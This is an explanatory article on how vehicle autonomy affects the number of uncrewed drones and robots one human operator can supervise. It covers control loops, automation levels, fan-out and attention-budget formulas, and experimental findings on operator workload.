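# How vehicle autonomy changes the number of uncrewed vehicles one operator can supervise

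## What does it mean for one person to supervise several vehicles?

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody on board. People operate it from a distance, and in military service they have often outnumbered the vehicles. In 2007, when *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues) reviewed the research on one person operating several drones, the American Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, still gave at least one operator per aircraft as the norm, and *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, repeats that baseline. Armed forces and delivery companies would both like each operator to supervise several vehicles, mainly because operators are expensive to train and employ.

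Operator capacity is the largest number of vehicles one person can supervise while the mission still meets a stated standard. It varies widely with the software. One person can hand-fly about one aircraft or supervise several that follow points on a map, and in field trials one person has directed about a hundred that take group commands. But the person does a different job in each case, so the figures are not directly comparable.

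Most of these jobs are forms of supervisory control. In manual control, the operator makes each correction herself. She sees the nose drop, pulls back the stick, sees the result and corrects again. In supervisory control, a computer makes those corrections, and the operator steps in from time to time to give an instruction or check on progress, much as someone sets a household thermostat and walks away. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could divide the work of running underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and much of the vocabulary for drones comes from that report. Because supervisory control needs only intermittent attention, the operator can attend to one vehicle while another operates on its own.

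### Three control loops

Cummings and colleagues divide the work of running a vehicle, such as a reconnaissance drone ordered to watch a bridge, into three nested control loops.

The innermost loop is motion control, which levels the drone at once when a gust rolls it to the left. The next loop is navigation, which gets the drone to the bridge on time by a route that avoids a no-fly zone. The outermost loop is mission management, which includes operating the camera, judging whether the truck on the bridge is the one the commander asked about, and deciding whether the drone should follow it or stay. In 2007 Cummings and colleagues argued that automation could not in general do mission management, because it takes judgment, experience and abstract reasoning.

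A further task, health monitoring, spans all three. A person or an automated system must monitor fuel, engine temperature and the radio link. Cummings and colleagues draw this task as a dashed line because an operator who is busy elsewhere does it only occasionally.

A failure in an inner loop disrupts the loops outside it. If the drone stalls, it can't follow its route or keep its camera on the truck. A mistake in the outer loop doesn't affect the inner ones, so the drone keeps flying even if the operator misidentifies the truck. An operator who has to fly by hand must therefore put flying first, even when identifying the truck is the purpose of the mission, and divide any remaining attention between the route and the camera. Cummings and colleagues attribute many Predator crashes to operators who were overloaded or who got this order of priority wrong.

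In a study reported in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), experienced military operators patrolled a border fence with a ground robot moving at 7 km/h and had to deal with about a hundred events in an hour. With one person driving and another watching the fence, the crew took 3 seconds on average to identify a hazard on the fence and missed 2% of hazards. One person doing both jobs took 9 seconds and missed 5%. Only three people worked alone, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect from the loops. In the two-person crew, the watcher had to tell the driver to stop, and the vehicle stopped late.

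### Four steps of autonomy

Adding autonomy means handing these loops to software, usually from the inside out. It is convenient to mark four steps.

| Step | What the operator does with the bridge drone | What passes to software |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Flies it with a stick | Nothing, or only some help with stability |
| Waypoint control | Marks points on a map that lead to the bridge | Motion control, and steering between the points |
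| Goal-based control | Orders "watch the bridge" | All of navigation, and sometimes the choice of which drone goes |
| Mission-level control | Orders a whole group to "watch every road into town" | Navigation for every vehicle, and the division of work among them |

With waypoint control, the drone steers itself, but a person still designs the route and has to redesign it when a new no-fly zone appears. With goal-based control, the person no longer has to design routes. If the software also chooses which drone to use, it takes over part of mission management.

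Mission-level control hands more of the work to software. The best-documented example comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that ran from 2017 and tested swarms of air and ground robots for small infantry units. Its last trial took place at a training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). In one OFFSET team, a single "swarm commander" chose from a set of prepared "plays", adjusted the chosen play to the situation and sent it to many vehicles at once. Julie Adams, a roboticist on that team, describes the arrangement in *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University podcast interview. None of this software decides whether the truck on the bridge is the right truck, and the operator can keep that decision at all four steps.

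### How much say the software has

The loops describe which work software does, but not how much authority it has while doing it. Researchers usually describe that authority with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, and at level 3 it narrows them to a selection. At levels 4 and 5 it recommends one, which a person must approve before anything happens. At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless a person stops it within a set time. From level 7 upwards it decides and acts without asking. Cummings and colleagues reduce the ten levels to six by combining 4 with 5 and grouping 7 to 10, because the human cannot take any action at levels 7 to 10.

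The boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most for operator capacity. Below it, under management by consent, software proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, under management by exception, software acts unless the operator vetoes in time. Management by consent requires the operator's attention for every decision. If eight drones each propose one action a minute, she has seven and a half seconds for each and no time for anything else. Under management by exception, she can let most proposals through and concentrate on the doubtful ones. Cummings and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which management by exception improved how operators scheduled the tasks of several drones.

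The drawback of management by exception is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately. During the Iraq war the US Army ran its Patriot air-defence missiles this way, giving operators about 15 seconds to veto. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings and colleagues treat the case as an example of automation bias. That is fair, but they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training, so even a sceptical operator would have had little to base a veto on.

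A vehicle's level of automation varies by function. The bridge drone might hold itself steady at level 10, propose its route at level 5 and leave the camera entirely to the operator at level 1, so "highly automated" would describe its flying but not its camera work. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings complained that her engineering students hear of a "level five" and set out to design to it, when any real mission mixes several levels, which may also change with the phase of flight. The mix matters a good deal for capacity, because an operator whose drones fly themselves flawlessly may still have to watch every camera.

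### Knowing what is going on

A veto is useful only if the operator knows what the vehicles are doing, what that means and what will happen next. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. In the bridge example, it might mean knowing that the drone is circling to the east with ten minutes of fuel left, that it therefore cannot follow the truck to the next town, and that in ten minutes nobody will be watching the bridge.

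Someone flying by hand picks up much of this from the act of flying, but a supervisor has to rebuild it from a screen after each switch between vehicles. According to Porat and colleagues, operators who switch between sources lose their orientation and respond more slowly and less accurately than when they stick to one kind of task. Autonomy thus frees the operator's time partly by removing the work that kept her informed.

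Adams argues in the interview that a display with every available detail will overload the operator, and her team used icons that showed a vehicle's condition at a glance. In OFFSET, the commander also had to notice what was missing, since vehicles regularly lost radio contact among the buildings.

### Which number?

Reports tend to give a single figure for how many vehicles one person ran, but that figure can mean at least four things. There are examples of most of these in OFFSET alone.

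The number of vehicles one person supervises can mean the number launched. DARPA's OFFSET program aimed to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a launch zone of limited size, which Brown (2023) calls "a daunting challenge" in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. Brown studied the resulting congestion, in which vehicles blocked one another and could not complete their assigned tactics. A launch count includes these blocked vehicles even though they contribute nothing to the mission.

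The number of vehicles tasked at once is a stricter count because it includes only those carrying out an order. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET system, asks whether one operator can command more than 150 vehicles "in tactical maneuvers". That is a harder test than launching 150. Even so, an order to fifty vehicles may take the operator no more thought than an order to one, and a count of tasked vehicles does not show how many separate orders the operator gave.

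An operator's capacity can also mean the team size at which performance peaks. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulator study of combat drones that scored each team by its total cost, including fuel, missed targets and delays. Combining experiments on people with an optimisation model, the researchers put the best team at two to four drones and predicted significantly worse results beyond about five. Extra vehicles help at first because they catch targets that a lone drone would miss, but past the peak, the operator's delays outweigh that benefit. The best team size and the largest tolerable one therefore differ, even when both are worked out from the same data.

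Finally, the figure can mean the number of vehicles at which the operator's workload passes a threshold. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the OFFSET commander's workload from five components. The estimate often exceeded the paper's overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Adams says the periods of overload lasted three to five minutes, typically at stressful moments such as on a day with 29-mile-an-hour winds, and that the commander never reported feeling unable to go on. A hundred vehicles was therefore sometimes too many by a strict workload test, though not by the test of mission completion, which is a fairly forgiving standard because it doesn't show whether a smaller swarm would have done the job better.

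Performance and workload can also change independently. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, people tended to report at least as much workload as usual for the new size, though their accuracy hardly changed. When the size changed by eight drones, accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease, while the differences in workload faded. A limit based on reported workload would therefore depend on what people had just been watching. The task involved only monitoring, and Hunt and colleagues point out that real operators would spend more time giving orders and handling new problems,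 so the experiment cannot show how many drones one person could supervise in a working swarm. They also consider it impractical to define a universal swarm size because the limit depends so much on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour. The same caution applies to fan-out, an estimate of capacity that researchers calculate from how long a vehicle can be left alone and how long it then needs attention.

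Whichever meaning applies, the number of vehicles also depends on which control loop the operator is working in. Porat and colleagues concluded that one experienced operator could monitor the health of about 15 drones, given good fault indicators. In one version of the display, operators reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th arrived. In the same laboratory, one operator could manage the missions and cameras of at most three drones.

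### The rest of the crew

All of these figures are for one operator, who rarely works alone. Adams recalls that her jobs on OFFSET ranged from basic research to charging batteries and setting out vehicles. Others on the team pulled robots off the field when it rained and rewrote code on the spot.

Batteries show why these people belong in the count. An off-the-shelf drone flies for about 20 minutes per charge, according to Adams, and the OFFSET missions were meant to last three hours or more. Keeping one drone on station for three hours therefore takes about nine batteries. The team wrote software that called up a replacement whenever a battery ran low, which spared the commander many decisions, but someone still had to change the batteries. If one commander directs a hundred vehicles while nine colleagues service them, the commander's ratio is one to a hundred and the unit's is one to ten.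 An army working out how many soldiers it needs should use the unit's ratio.

Adding operators can reduce some errors while increasing others. Porat and colleagues compared three people running three drones with one person running all three using additional software tools. The trio missed fewer of the vehicles leaving a building, 1% against 3%, but reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, against 8% for the lone operator, because they were not fully aware of what the others were doing. John Senders, a human-factors researcher whom Porat and colleagues quote, said that the ratio of drones to operators becomes irrelevant once the whole team is treated as the unit. This is reasonable for staffing, but less convincing where only one member of the team may approve an action, because every proposal must then wait for that person's attention, however many others are on hand.

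## Why should more autonomy raise the number, and where should the gain stop?

When every approval has to come from one person, the number of vehicles she can run depends on how much of her time each one takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, expressed this with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Their estimate of how many vehicles one person can run is

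fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a ground robot drives for 90 seconds before an obstacle stops it, and the operator needs 30 seconds to get it moving again. During those 90 seconds she can help three other robots, so the fan-out is 90 ÷ 30 + 1, or 4. If she has to drive the robot by remote control, it does nothing useful without her, so its neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about 1.

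### What autonomy does to the two terms

Autonomy mainly lengthens neglect time, which is how long a robot can go before it needs help. A robot that can find its own way round a tree has a longer neglect time than one that stops at the trunk. Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, so the same robot will need help sooner in a dense wood than in a field.

The effect on interaction time is harder to predict. It falls if the software suggests a route and the operator only has to check it, but it can rise when orders take longer to give. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself and takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders would take so long that the operator could have less time for other robots. Making a robot more sophisticated can also shorten neglect time, because people who don't understand or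 trust it give it cautious goals and step in early.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. They first tried to measure neglect time by setting robots loose and timing them until they stopped making progress. The figures were too high because real users saw trouble coming and intervened. So Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress between one command and the next, and divided that by interaction time.

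In the main test, eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. The controls were the same throughout, but the robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles. The simplest kind stopped at the first one. A second kind bounced off and tried again, and a third planned a path around nearby obstacles its sensors detected. On average, users kept 1.46 of the simple robots moving at once, 2.94 of the bouncing ones and 5.11 of the planners. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planners was 9.09.

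The effort per interaction was about the same for all three kinds, as expected with identical controls. Olsen and Wood calculated it from the other two figures, so this is a consistency check, not an independent measurement. When they also ran the race on a smaller display that forced users to scroll, the number of planners in motion fell from 5.11 to 3.97, although the robots were no less capable.

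A high fan-out does not necessarily mean more work gets done. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the simple robots, users kept 2.54 of them moving at the slowest setting and only 0.89 at the fastest. A slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so it needs less attention, but it also covers less ground. A designer could therefore raise fan-out just by slowing every vehicle down.

### An attention budget

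Fan-out treats interaction time as a single lump. To see where automation stops helping, it is better to divide the operator's work on each vehicle into four kinds: steering it, planning its route, judging what its camera shows, and reorienting after a switch from another vehicle. This gives

capacity = available attention ÷ (steering + routing + judgment + reorientation)

with everything in seconds over the same period, and the answer rounded down to whole vehicles.

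*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. On that basis, an operator can attend to vehicles for about 420 of every 600 seconds.

The times per vehicle in the following example are invented.

| What the operator still does | Seconds per vehicle in every 600 | Capacity |
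|---|---|---|
| Steering, routing, judgment and reorientation | 300 + 60 + 40 + 10 = 410 | 1 |
| Routing, judgment and reorientation | 60 + 40 + 10 = 110 | 3 |
| Judgment and reorientation | 40 + 10 = 50 | 8 |
| Half the judgment, and reorientation | 20 + 10 = 30 | 14 |

Automating the steering saves 300 seconds per vehicle and adds two vehicles. Automating the routing saves only 60 seconds but adds five, and halving the judgment work saves 20 seconds and adds six. Each step saves less time but adds more vehicles because it reduces a load that is already smaller. Cutting ten seconds from a load of 410 seconds frees about 2% of the operator's time, while cutting ten from a load of 50 frees 20%.

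Olsen and Wood's results follow the same pattern. A user who can keep 1.46 simple robots going spends about 68% of her attention on each. That share falls to 34% for a bouncing robot and 20% for a planner. The second improvement saved much less attention per robot than the first, yet it added more robots. From these early steps alone, someone might expect the gains to keep growing.

In the invented example, the gain stops at eight vehicles as long as the judgment work stays the same. The operator no longer spends any time on steering, so a better autopilot can't save her any more time. It might burn less fuel or cope better with wind, but she still needs 50 seconds per vehicle for the camera and reorientation. This is a plateau, a range over which added autonomy does not raise operator capacity.

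A plateau can also come at the start. If engineers automate routing first and leave the operator to steer by hand, the load falls from 410 seconds to 350 and she can still run only one vehicle, even if the routing software works perfectly, because routing was not the task that took most of her time. The time each task takes also depends on the mission. If the judgment takes 200 seconds per vehicle instead of 40, she can run only two vehicles even with both steering and routing automated.

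### The cost of switching

Reorientation is the smallest item in the example, but it may be the hardest to reduce. Olsen and Goodrich think the need to regain context after each switch probably contributes most to an upper bound on fan-out, however capable the robots are. With a mixed fleet, the operator also has to adjust to what each vehicle can do.

Reorientation probably takes longer with a larger fleet, since the operator has more vehicles to look over before choosing the next one. If each extra vehicle added 2 seconds to the reorientation time of every vehicle, seven vehicles in the invented example would need 62 seconds each, or 434 in all, which is more time than the operator has. She could then supervise six vehicles instead of eight.

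Software can choose the next vehicle for the operator, though each method has a drawback. With strict rotation, an urgent case may wait behind several vehicles that need nothing. If the software picks the vehicle that has made the least progress, it will keep selecting a robot with a broken wheel that should be abandoned. Olsen and Goodrich add that automatic selection may even lengthen the time the operator needs to reorient, because she does not know why the software picked that vehicle.

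The 10 seconds in the example is only a rough figure, because Cummings and Mitchell could not separate reorientation from the rest of the interaction. They could tell from cursor movements and clicks which aircraft an operator was working on, but not when she had reoriented herself.

### When the judgment comes from the area

In the examples so far, each vehicle has added its own judgment work, as when eight drones watch eight different bridges. In a search, however, the number of objects to examine may depend on the ground rather than the number of drones. If a valley contains thirty trucks, sending more drones will find them sooner, but the number of trucks to examine will still be thirty.

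Suppose the operator needs 300 seconds in every 600 to judge everything of interest in the area, however many drones share the search. Steering and routing are automatic, as before. She has 120 seconds left, and at 10 seconds of reorientation per vehicle that is enough for 12. The sum is now

capacity = (available attention − judgment for the whole area) ÷ reorientation per vehicle

Capacity therefore depends heavily on what is on the ground. If the judgment takes only 150 seconds, 270 seconds remain and the operator could run 27 vehicles. If a market day fills the valley with traffic and the judgment takes 420 seconds, no time remains and her capacity is zero, even though every drone flies itself. In practice she would probably keep the drones up and leave some images unexamined, so the mission would no longer meet its standard.

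Real searches fall between the two versions. Two drones may photograph the same truck from different sides and give the operator two images to judge, or an extra drone may reach ground that would otherwise go unsearched.

### Why vehicles wait

These sums use averages, which overstate capacity because several vehicles can need help at once. Suppose each of the eight drones in the invented example needs one 50-second session with the operator every ten minutes. The total is 400 seconds, well within the budget. But if three drones need her at the same time, the second waits 50 seconds and the third waits 100, which may be too long for a drone heading into a no-fly zone.

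A standard result from queueing theory shows how quickly these waits build up. If requests arrive at random and each takes the same time, then

average wait = (busy share × time per request) ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

where the busy share is the fraction of the operator's time that requests take up. With eight drones she is busy two-thirds of the time and the average wait is 50 seconds. With ten drones it is 125 seconds, and with eleven it is 275. The formula applies to an endless stream of requests, so it exaggerates the waits for a small fleet, in which a drone that is already waiting makes no new request. Still, it explains why a limit well short of 100% is sensible. The original fan-out formula has no such margin. A neglect time of 550 seconds and an interaction time of 50 give a fan-out of 12, at which the operator would never have a free moment and any collision between requests would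 put her behind.

Collisions are only part of the problem. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of waiting:

- Interaction waiting is the time a vehicle spends in a degraded state while the operator works out what to do about it and gives the command.
- Queue waiting is the time it spends while she is busy with another vehicle.
- Waiting from lost situation awareness is the time during which a vehicle needs her and she has not noticed.

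They count the first kind as part of interaction time and add the other two to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With a neglect time of 550 seconds and an interaction time of 50 seconds, adding a 50-second wait lowers the estimate from 12 vehicles to 6.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated strike aircraft. Interaction waiting averaged 82 seconds, queue waiting 35, and waiting from lost awareness 264. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in a quiet scenario and 72% in a busy one. But they inferred lost awareness whenever an aircraft needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task, so someone who had seen the problem and was silently thinking about it could have been counted as unaware.

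With these waits included, predicted capacity in the busy scenario dropped by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the decision software. An estimate of ten vehicles would fall to about six at best and three at worst. The 36% drop came under management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it. Some waiting remained because the operator still had to notice when an aircraft needed a new plan, and at times she did not.

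This limit differs from the one in the attention budget, which counts every idle second as available. An operator with spare time can still leave a drone circling because she has forgotten about it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) concluded in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the earlier report on the same experiment, that such waiting is difficult to eliminate and that there will therefore be a clear upper limit on the number of vehicles one person can supervise. That is plausible, but three people per version of the software is a small sample for so broad a conclusion. Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few people, and they offer the extended formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

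Vehicles also wait longer as the operator gets busier, partly because of the queue and partly because of inefficient attention. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that the attention delays were longer when operators were busy more of the time. Including that relationship in a simulation made its predictions for other teams of vehicles more accurate.

### How well the formulas predict

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared both formulas with observed results. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", along with any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the user had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for interpreting a sensor image. Teams of six collected more objects than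 smaller teams, but teams of eight collected no more than teams of six. The larger teams also lost more robots, and the best size overall was between four and six.

The original formula gave a different estimate for each team size because neglect time depended on how many robots the user had. People with two robots had time to keep changing their routes, so each robot spent little time alone. When they had eight, they set distant goals and let the robots run on their own. The estimate therefore rose almost in proportion to team size, and it fell within the observed range only when the data came from teams of six or eight. An engineer who tested a prototype with two vehicles would have underestimated how many an operator could handle.

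The extended formula gave much steadier estimates, but they were too low. The formula is meant to set an upper limit, and people exceeded it. Double counting may be part of the reason. While one robot queues, the operator is working on another, so the same minute can count as waiting time for the first and interaction time for the second. The formula is probably more useful for showing that waiting matters than for deciding how many vehicles to put in a fleet.

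A simulation can avoid some of these problems by not relying on averages. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme recorded what vehicles did with and without an operator's attention, how long operators took to choose the next vehicle, and which one they chose. They then used those records to simulate the mission thousands of times. The model used data from operators who had no extra automation to predict how others would perform with it, and most predictions fell within the margin of error of the observed results.

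The model predicted that letting vehicles choose their own goals would reduce losses in teams of two, but the observed losses were higher than predicted. Crandall and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that operators trusted the automation too much. The model relied on records of people working without this automation, so it could not have captured any such change in their behaviour.

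## How much do automatic flight and waypoint following add?

In the invented attention budget, automating the steering raised capacity from one vehicle to three. The best-documented test of this step used only two vehicles, and even two proved difficult. The test arose because the US Army wanted to move from two pilots for each reconnaissance drone to one pilot for every two drones. Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, saw an encouraging precedent in the 1980s, when Boeing convinced the US aviation regulator that automation would let two people fly large airliners instead of three. In their first experiment, 18 student pilots each flew one simulated drone, and the next experiment added a second.

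### One pilot, two drones

For that experiment, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, recruited 36 student pilots, all with at least a private licence, and offered small cash prizes for the best scores. Each pilot flew one mission with a single drone and another with two. Every drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad. A mission had ten legs of 10 to 12 km, and the pilot had three jobs:

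- Navigation meant flying to a set of map coordinates, circling the building there, zooming in and answering a question such as how many tanks stood beside it.
- Search meant spotting a camouflaged bunker somewhere along each leg, then circling it and reporting the weapons around it.
- System monitoring meant watching four gauges and reporting any that drifted into the red. A failure cleared itself after about 30 seconds if the pilot missed it.

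Twelve pilots had no aids and steered by twisting the joystick. Another twelve had an autopilot, so they typed in the coordinates and the drone flew straight there. The other twelve steered by hand but heard their instructions and an alarm for each failure, instead of reading a message box and watching the gauges.

Steering by hand was much easier here than in real flying. The drone held its own speed and height, there was no wind, and it flew straight if the pilot did nothing. Motion control was therefore largely automatic even for pilots who steered by hand, and the autopilot took over only the steering between points. A pilot who had to keep a drone level in gusts would probably have gained more from the autopilot.

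Each cell in this table gives the result with one drone, then with two.

| | No aids | Autopilot | Spoken instructions and alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57%, 40% | 92%, 79% | 45%, 28% |
| Failures noticed | 85%, 73% | 93%, 83% | 92%, 98% |
| Seconds to notice a failure | 7.2, 10.9 | 8.3, 11.2 | 3.6, 3.9 |

The autopilot helped most with the search for bunkers, which pilots still did themselves. Pilots who steered by hand strayed so far off course that only 73% of the bunkers appeared on camera with one drone and 68% with two, while the autopilot flew over all of them. The autopilot also freed pilots' attention for the search. Among the bunkers that appeared on camera, pilots with one drone spotted 76% without the autopilot and 92% with it. With two drones, they spotted 52% without it and 79% with it. By a rough estimate, straighter flying accounts for about half of the autopilot's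 benefit with one drone, while freed attention accounts for about two-thirds of it with two.

The autopilot helped much less with monitoring the gauges. Pilots took just as long to notice a failure with it as without it, and its effect on failure detection was not statistically significant, although Wickens and colleagues credit it with better detection in their discussion. The alarms did help, because a pilot can hear an alarm while looking at the other drone's screen. With two drones, the pilots who had alarms caught 98% of failures in about four seconds. The alarms did not help with the search, because pilots had to find bunkers by sight.

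The autopilot also reduced how much pilots had to remember. Pilots could call up their instructions again at any time. With one drone, unaided pilots did so 2.9 times per leg, compared with 1.5 times for pilots with the autopilot. Adding a second drone increased these requests in every group, but least in the autopilot group, where pilots no longer had to remember where each drone was going. Some of what looks like steering work is therefore the work of reorienting after switching between drones.

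### What the autopilot left untouched

Neither aid significantly changed how accurately pilots reported what they saw at the targets. This fits how Wickens and colleagues scored each task's demands on perception, thought and response, each from 0 to 2. Flying by hand scored 1 on all three. The autopilot reduced those scores to 0.5 for perception and 0 for thought and response, but inspecting a target scored 2 on all three in every condition.

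The summed scores of simultaneous tasks predicted bunker detection well, with a correlation of 0.93 across the six combinations of aid and number of drones. However, that correlation rests on only six points, and the experimenters chose the scores themselves. The same sums barely predicted how fast pilots noticed failures (a correlation of 0.18), because they left out whether a pilot could hear a warning or had to see it.

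Inspection was harder when both drones needed attention at once. Unaided pilots took longer to finish two overlapping tasks on different drones than the two tasks would have taken one after the other. Wickens and colleagues attribute the extra time to switching between tasks. The autopilot reduced this delay, probably because the pilot no longer had to check a course in the middle of an inspection. A second drone also added roughly three seconds to the time pilots needed to notice a failure on the gauges. From this, Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots were alternating between the two screens about every three seconds, though they did not track eye movements.

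In the earlier experiment with one drone, an audible alarm did not help pilots while they were zoomed in on a target. Wickens and Dixon call this narrowing of attention cognitive tunnelling. It largely disappeared among pilots with alarms in the second experiment, and Wickens and colleagues credit the newly introduced cash prizes. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no group without prizes for comparison. If they are right, measured capacity depends partly on how hard people try, and an operator late in a quiet night shift may not perform as well as a student competing for ten dollars.

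### Were two drones feasible?

Wickens and colleagues give "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one pilot can handle two drones. Pilots with two drones still reached the targets and reported on them accurately, but they missed more of the bunkers along the way than with one.

Assuming that each drone passed one bunker per leg, a pilot with the autopilot found about 9 of 10 bunkers with one drone and 16 of 20 with two. Unaided pilots found about 6 with one drone and 8 with two. In both cases, adding the second drone increased the total found but also the share missed. Two drones are therefore the better choice for getting as many sightings as possible, with or without the autopilot. But someone checking a road before a convoy uses it would care more about the share missed, and might prefer one drone with an autopilot.

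The "yes" also depends on a reliable autopilot. The simulated autopilot was essentially perfect, and Wickens and colleagues expected substantial problems with one that was not. The autopilot freed attention because pilots could stop watching the map. If it sometimes wandered off course, they would have to watch two maps again, and checking would use up much of the time it had saved. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang similarly proposed in 2005 that reliable automation could let one person fully control two drones, but that unreliable automation would make this harder.

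### Driving a robot or giving it waypoints

Researchers who work with ground robots usually compare waypoint control with teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, had 16 people guide a simulated robot through a maze while solving two-digit arithmetic problems, which simulated having other robots to attend to. People either drove the robot or placed a series of waypoints for it to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck and needed help.

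Without an alert, people took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot when it had been following waypoints than when they had been driving it. Waypoint following had freed them to do the arithmetic, so they were not watching the robot. Cummings and Mitchell attributed the same kind of delay to lost situation awareness. A beep and a flashing icon were enough to remove the difference, though an alarm that often went off for no reason would presumably work less well.

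In another experiment, Goodrich and colleagues gave 23 people three robots and a series of goals that appeared at random places. People had to drive some of the robots, while others could find their own way to a chosen area. People were meant to attend to the robots in turn, but in the most complicated maze the driven robots could not be left alone long enough for that. A model based on taking turns therefore predicted that teams with two or three driven robots would be slow.

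People did better than predicted because they stopped driving the robots in turn. They spread the robots around the maze, drove whichever was closest to a goal and ignored goals that were far from any robot. Goodrich and colleagues compare this to a "zone defense" in sport. One person nominally controlled three robots, but some were probably parked much of the time, so this should not count as a capacity of three.

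### How long is too long?

Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat performance as a curve that falls while the operator is away and recovers when she returns. They sketch a curve for a teleoperated robot that starts high but drops steeply, because the robot fails almost at once without its driver. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat but lower, and the curve for a robot that follows waypoints lies in between.

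Suppose a robot's progress falls steadily from 100% to 50% of its best over two minutes. The neglect time is 24 seconds if the mission requires at least 90%, and 96 seconds if 60% is enough. With an interaction time of 24 seconds in both cases, the same robot has a fan-out of 2 at the 90% standard and 5 at the 60% standard. Interaction time can also depend on the standard, since it takes longer to bring a robot back to a high level than to a mediocre one.

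Crandall and colleagues point out that the robot's performance may keep falling while the operator reorients, so she has to return before it drops to the minimum standard. In the example above, if that standard is 90% and she needs 6 seconds to reorient, she can stay away for only 18 of the 24 seconds.

They also say that a mixed team is feasible only if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose she has three robots that follow waypoints, each with a neglect time of 2 minutes and an interaction time of 20 seconds. Attending to the other two takes 40 seconds, so the team is feasible. If she adds a robot that she has to drive, with a neglect time of 2 seconds, the team is no longer feasible, because she cannot attend to the other three in 2 seconds. One vehicle without waypoint control can therefore cancel the benefit of having it on all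 the others.

### Obstacles, delay and position errors

An autopilot gives a longer neglect time in open sky than waypoint following does in rubble. The simulated drones flew at 70 knots on a map with no obstacles and took about five minutes to cover a leg. A robot crossing a collapsed building might meet something it cannot handle every few metres. Crandall and colleagues expect branching paths to shorten neglect time just as clutter does, because both make the robot's behaviour less predictable.

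Errors in a robot's estimate of its own position make clutter harder to navigate. Olsen and Wood describe a simple robot that is commanded with a direction and a distance. It may drift left into some trees, or misjudge the distance travelled and overshoot into a dead end, where it needs several more commands to get out. If the distance estimate is off by 2%, a robot sent 50 metres down a corridor stops a metre from the right place, which may be enough to miss a doorway but would make no difference to a drone at 6,000 feet.

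Position errors can take up the operator's time even when nothing goes wrong. Olsen and Wood note that if she does not trust the robot's distance estimate, she may watch the robot to make sure it stops where it should. While she watches, she can't attend to another robot, even though this one is working by itself.

Communication delay affects teleoperation most, because the operator steers from an old picture and every correction she makes takes time to reach the vehicle. With waypoint control, the vehicle makes the corrections on board, so the delay affects only the occasional order. The delay still shortens the time that she can safely leave the vehicle unattended. Suppose a ground robot moving at half a metre per second has 2 metres of clear path, so it will hit something in 4 seconds. If the picture takes a second to reach her and her command takes another second to get back, she has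 only 2 of those 4 seconds in which to react. For a drone five minutes from its next waypoint, the same delay takes up 2 seconds out of 300.

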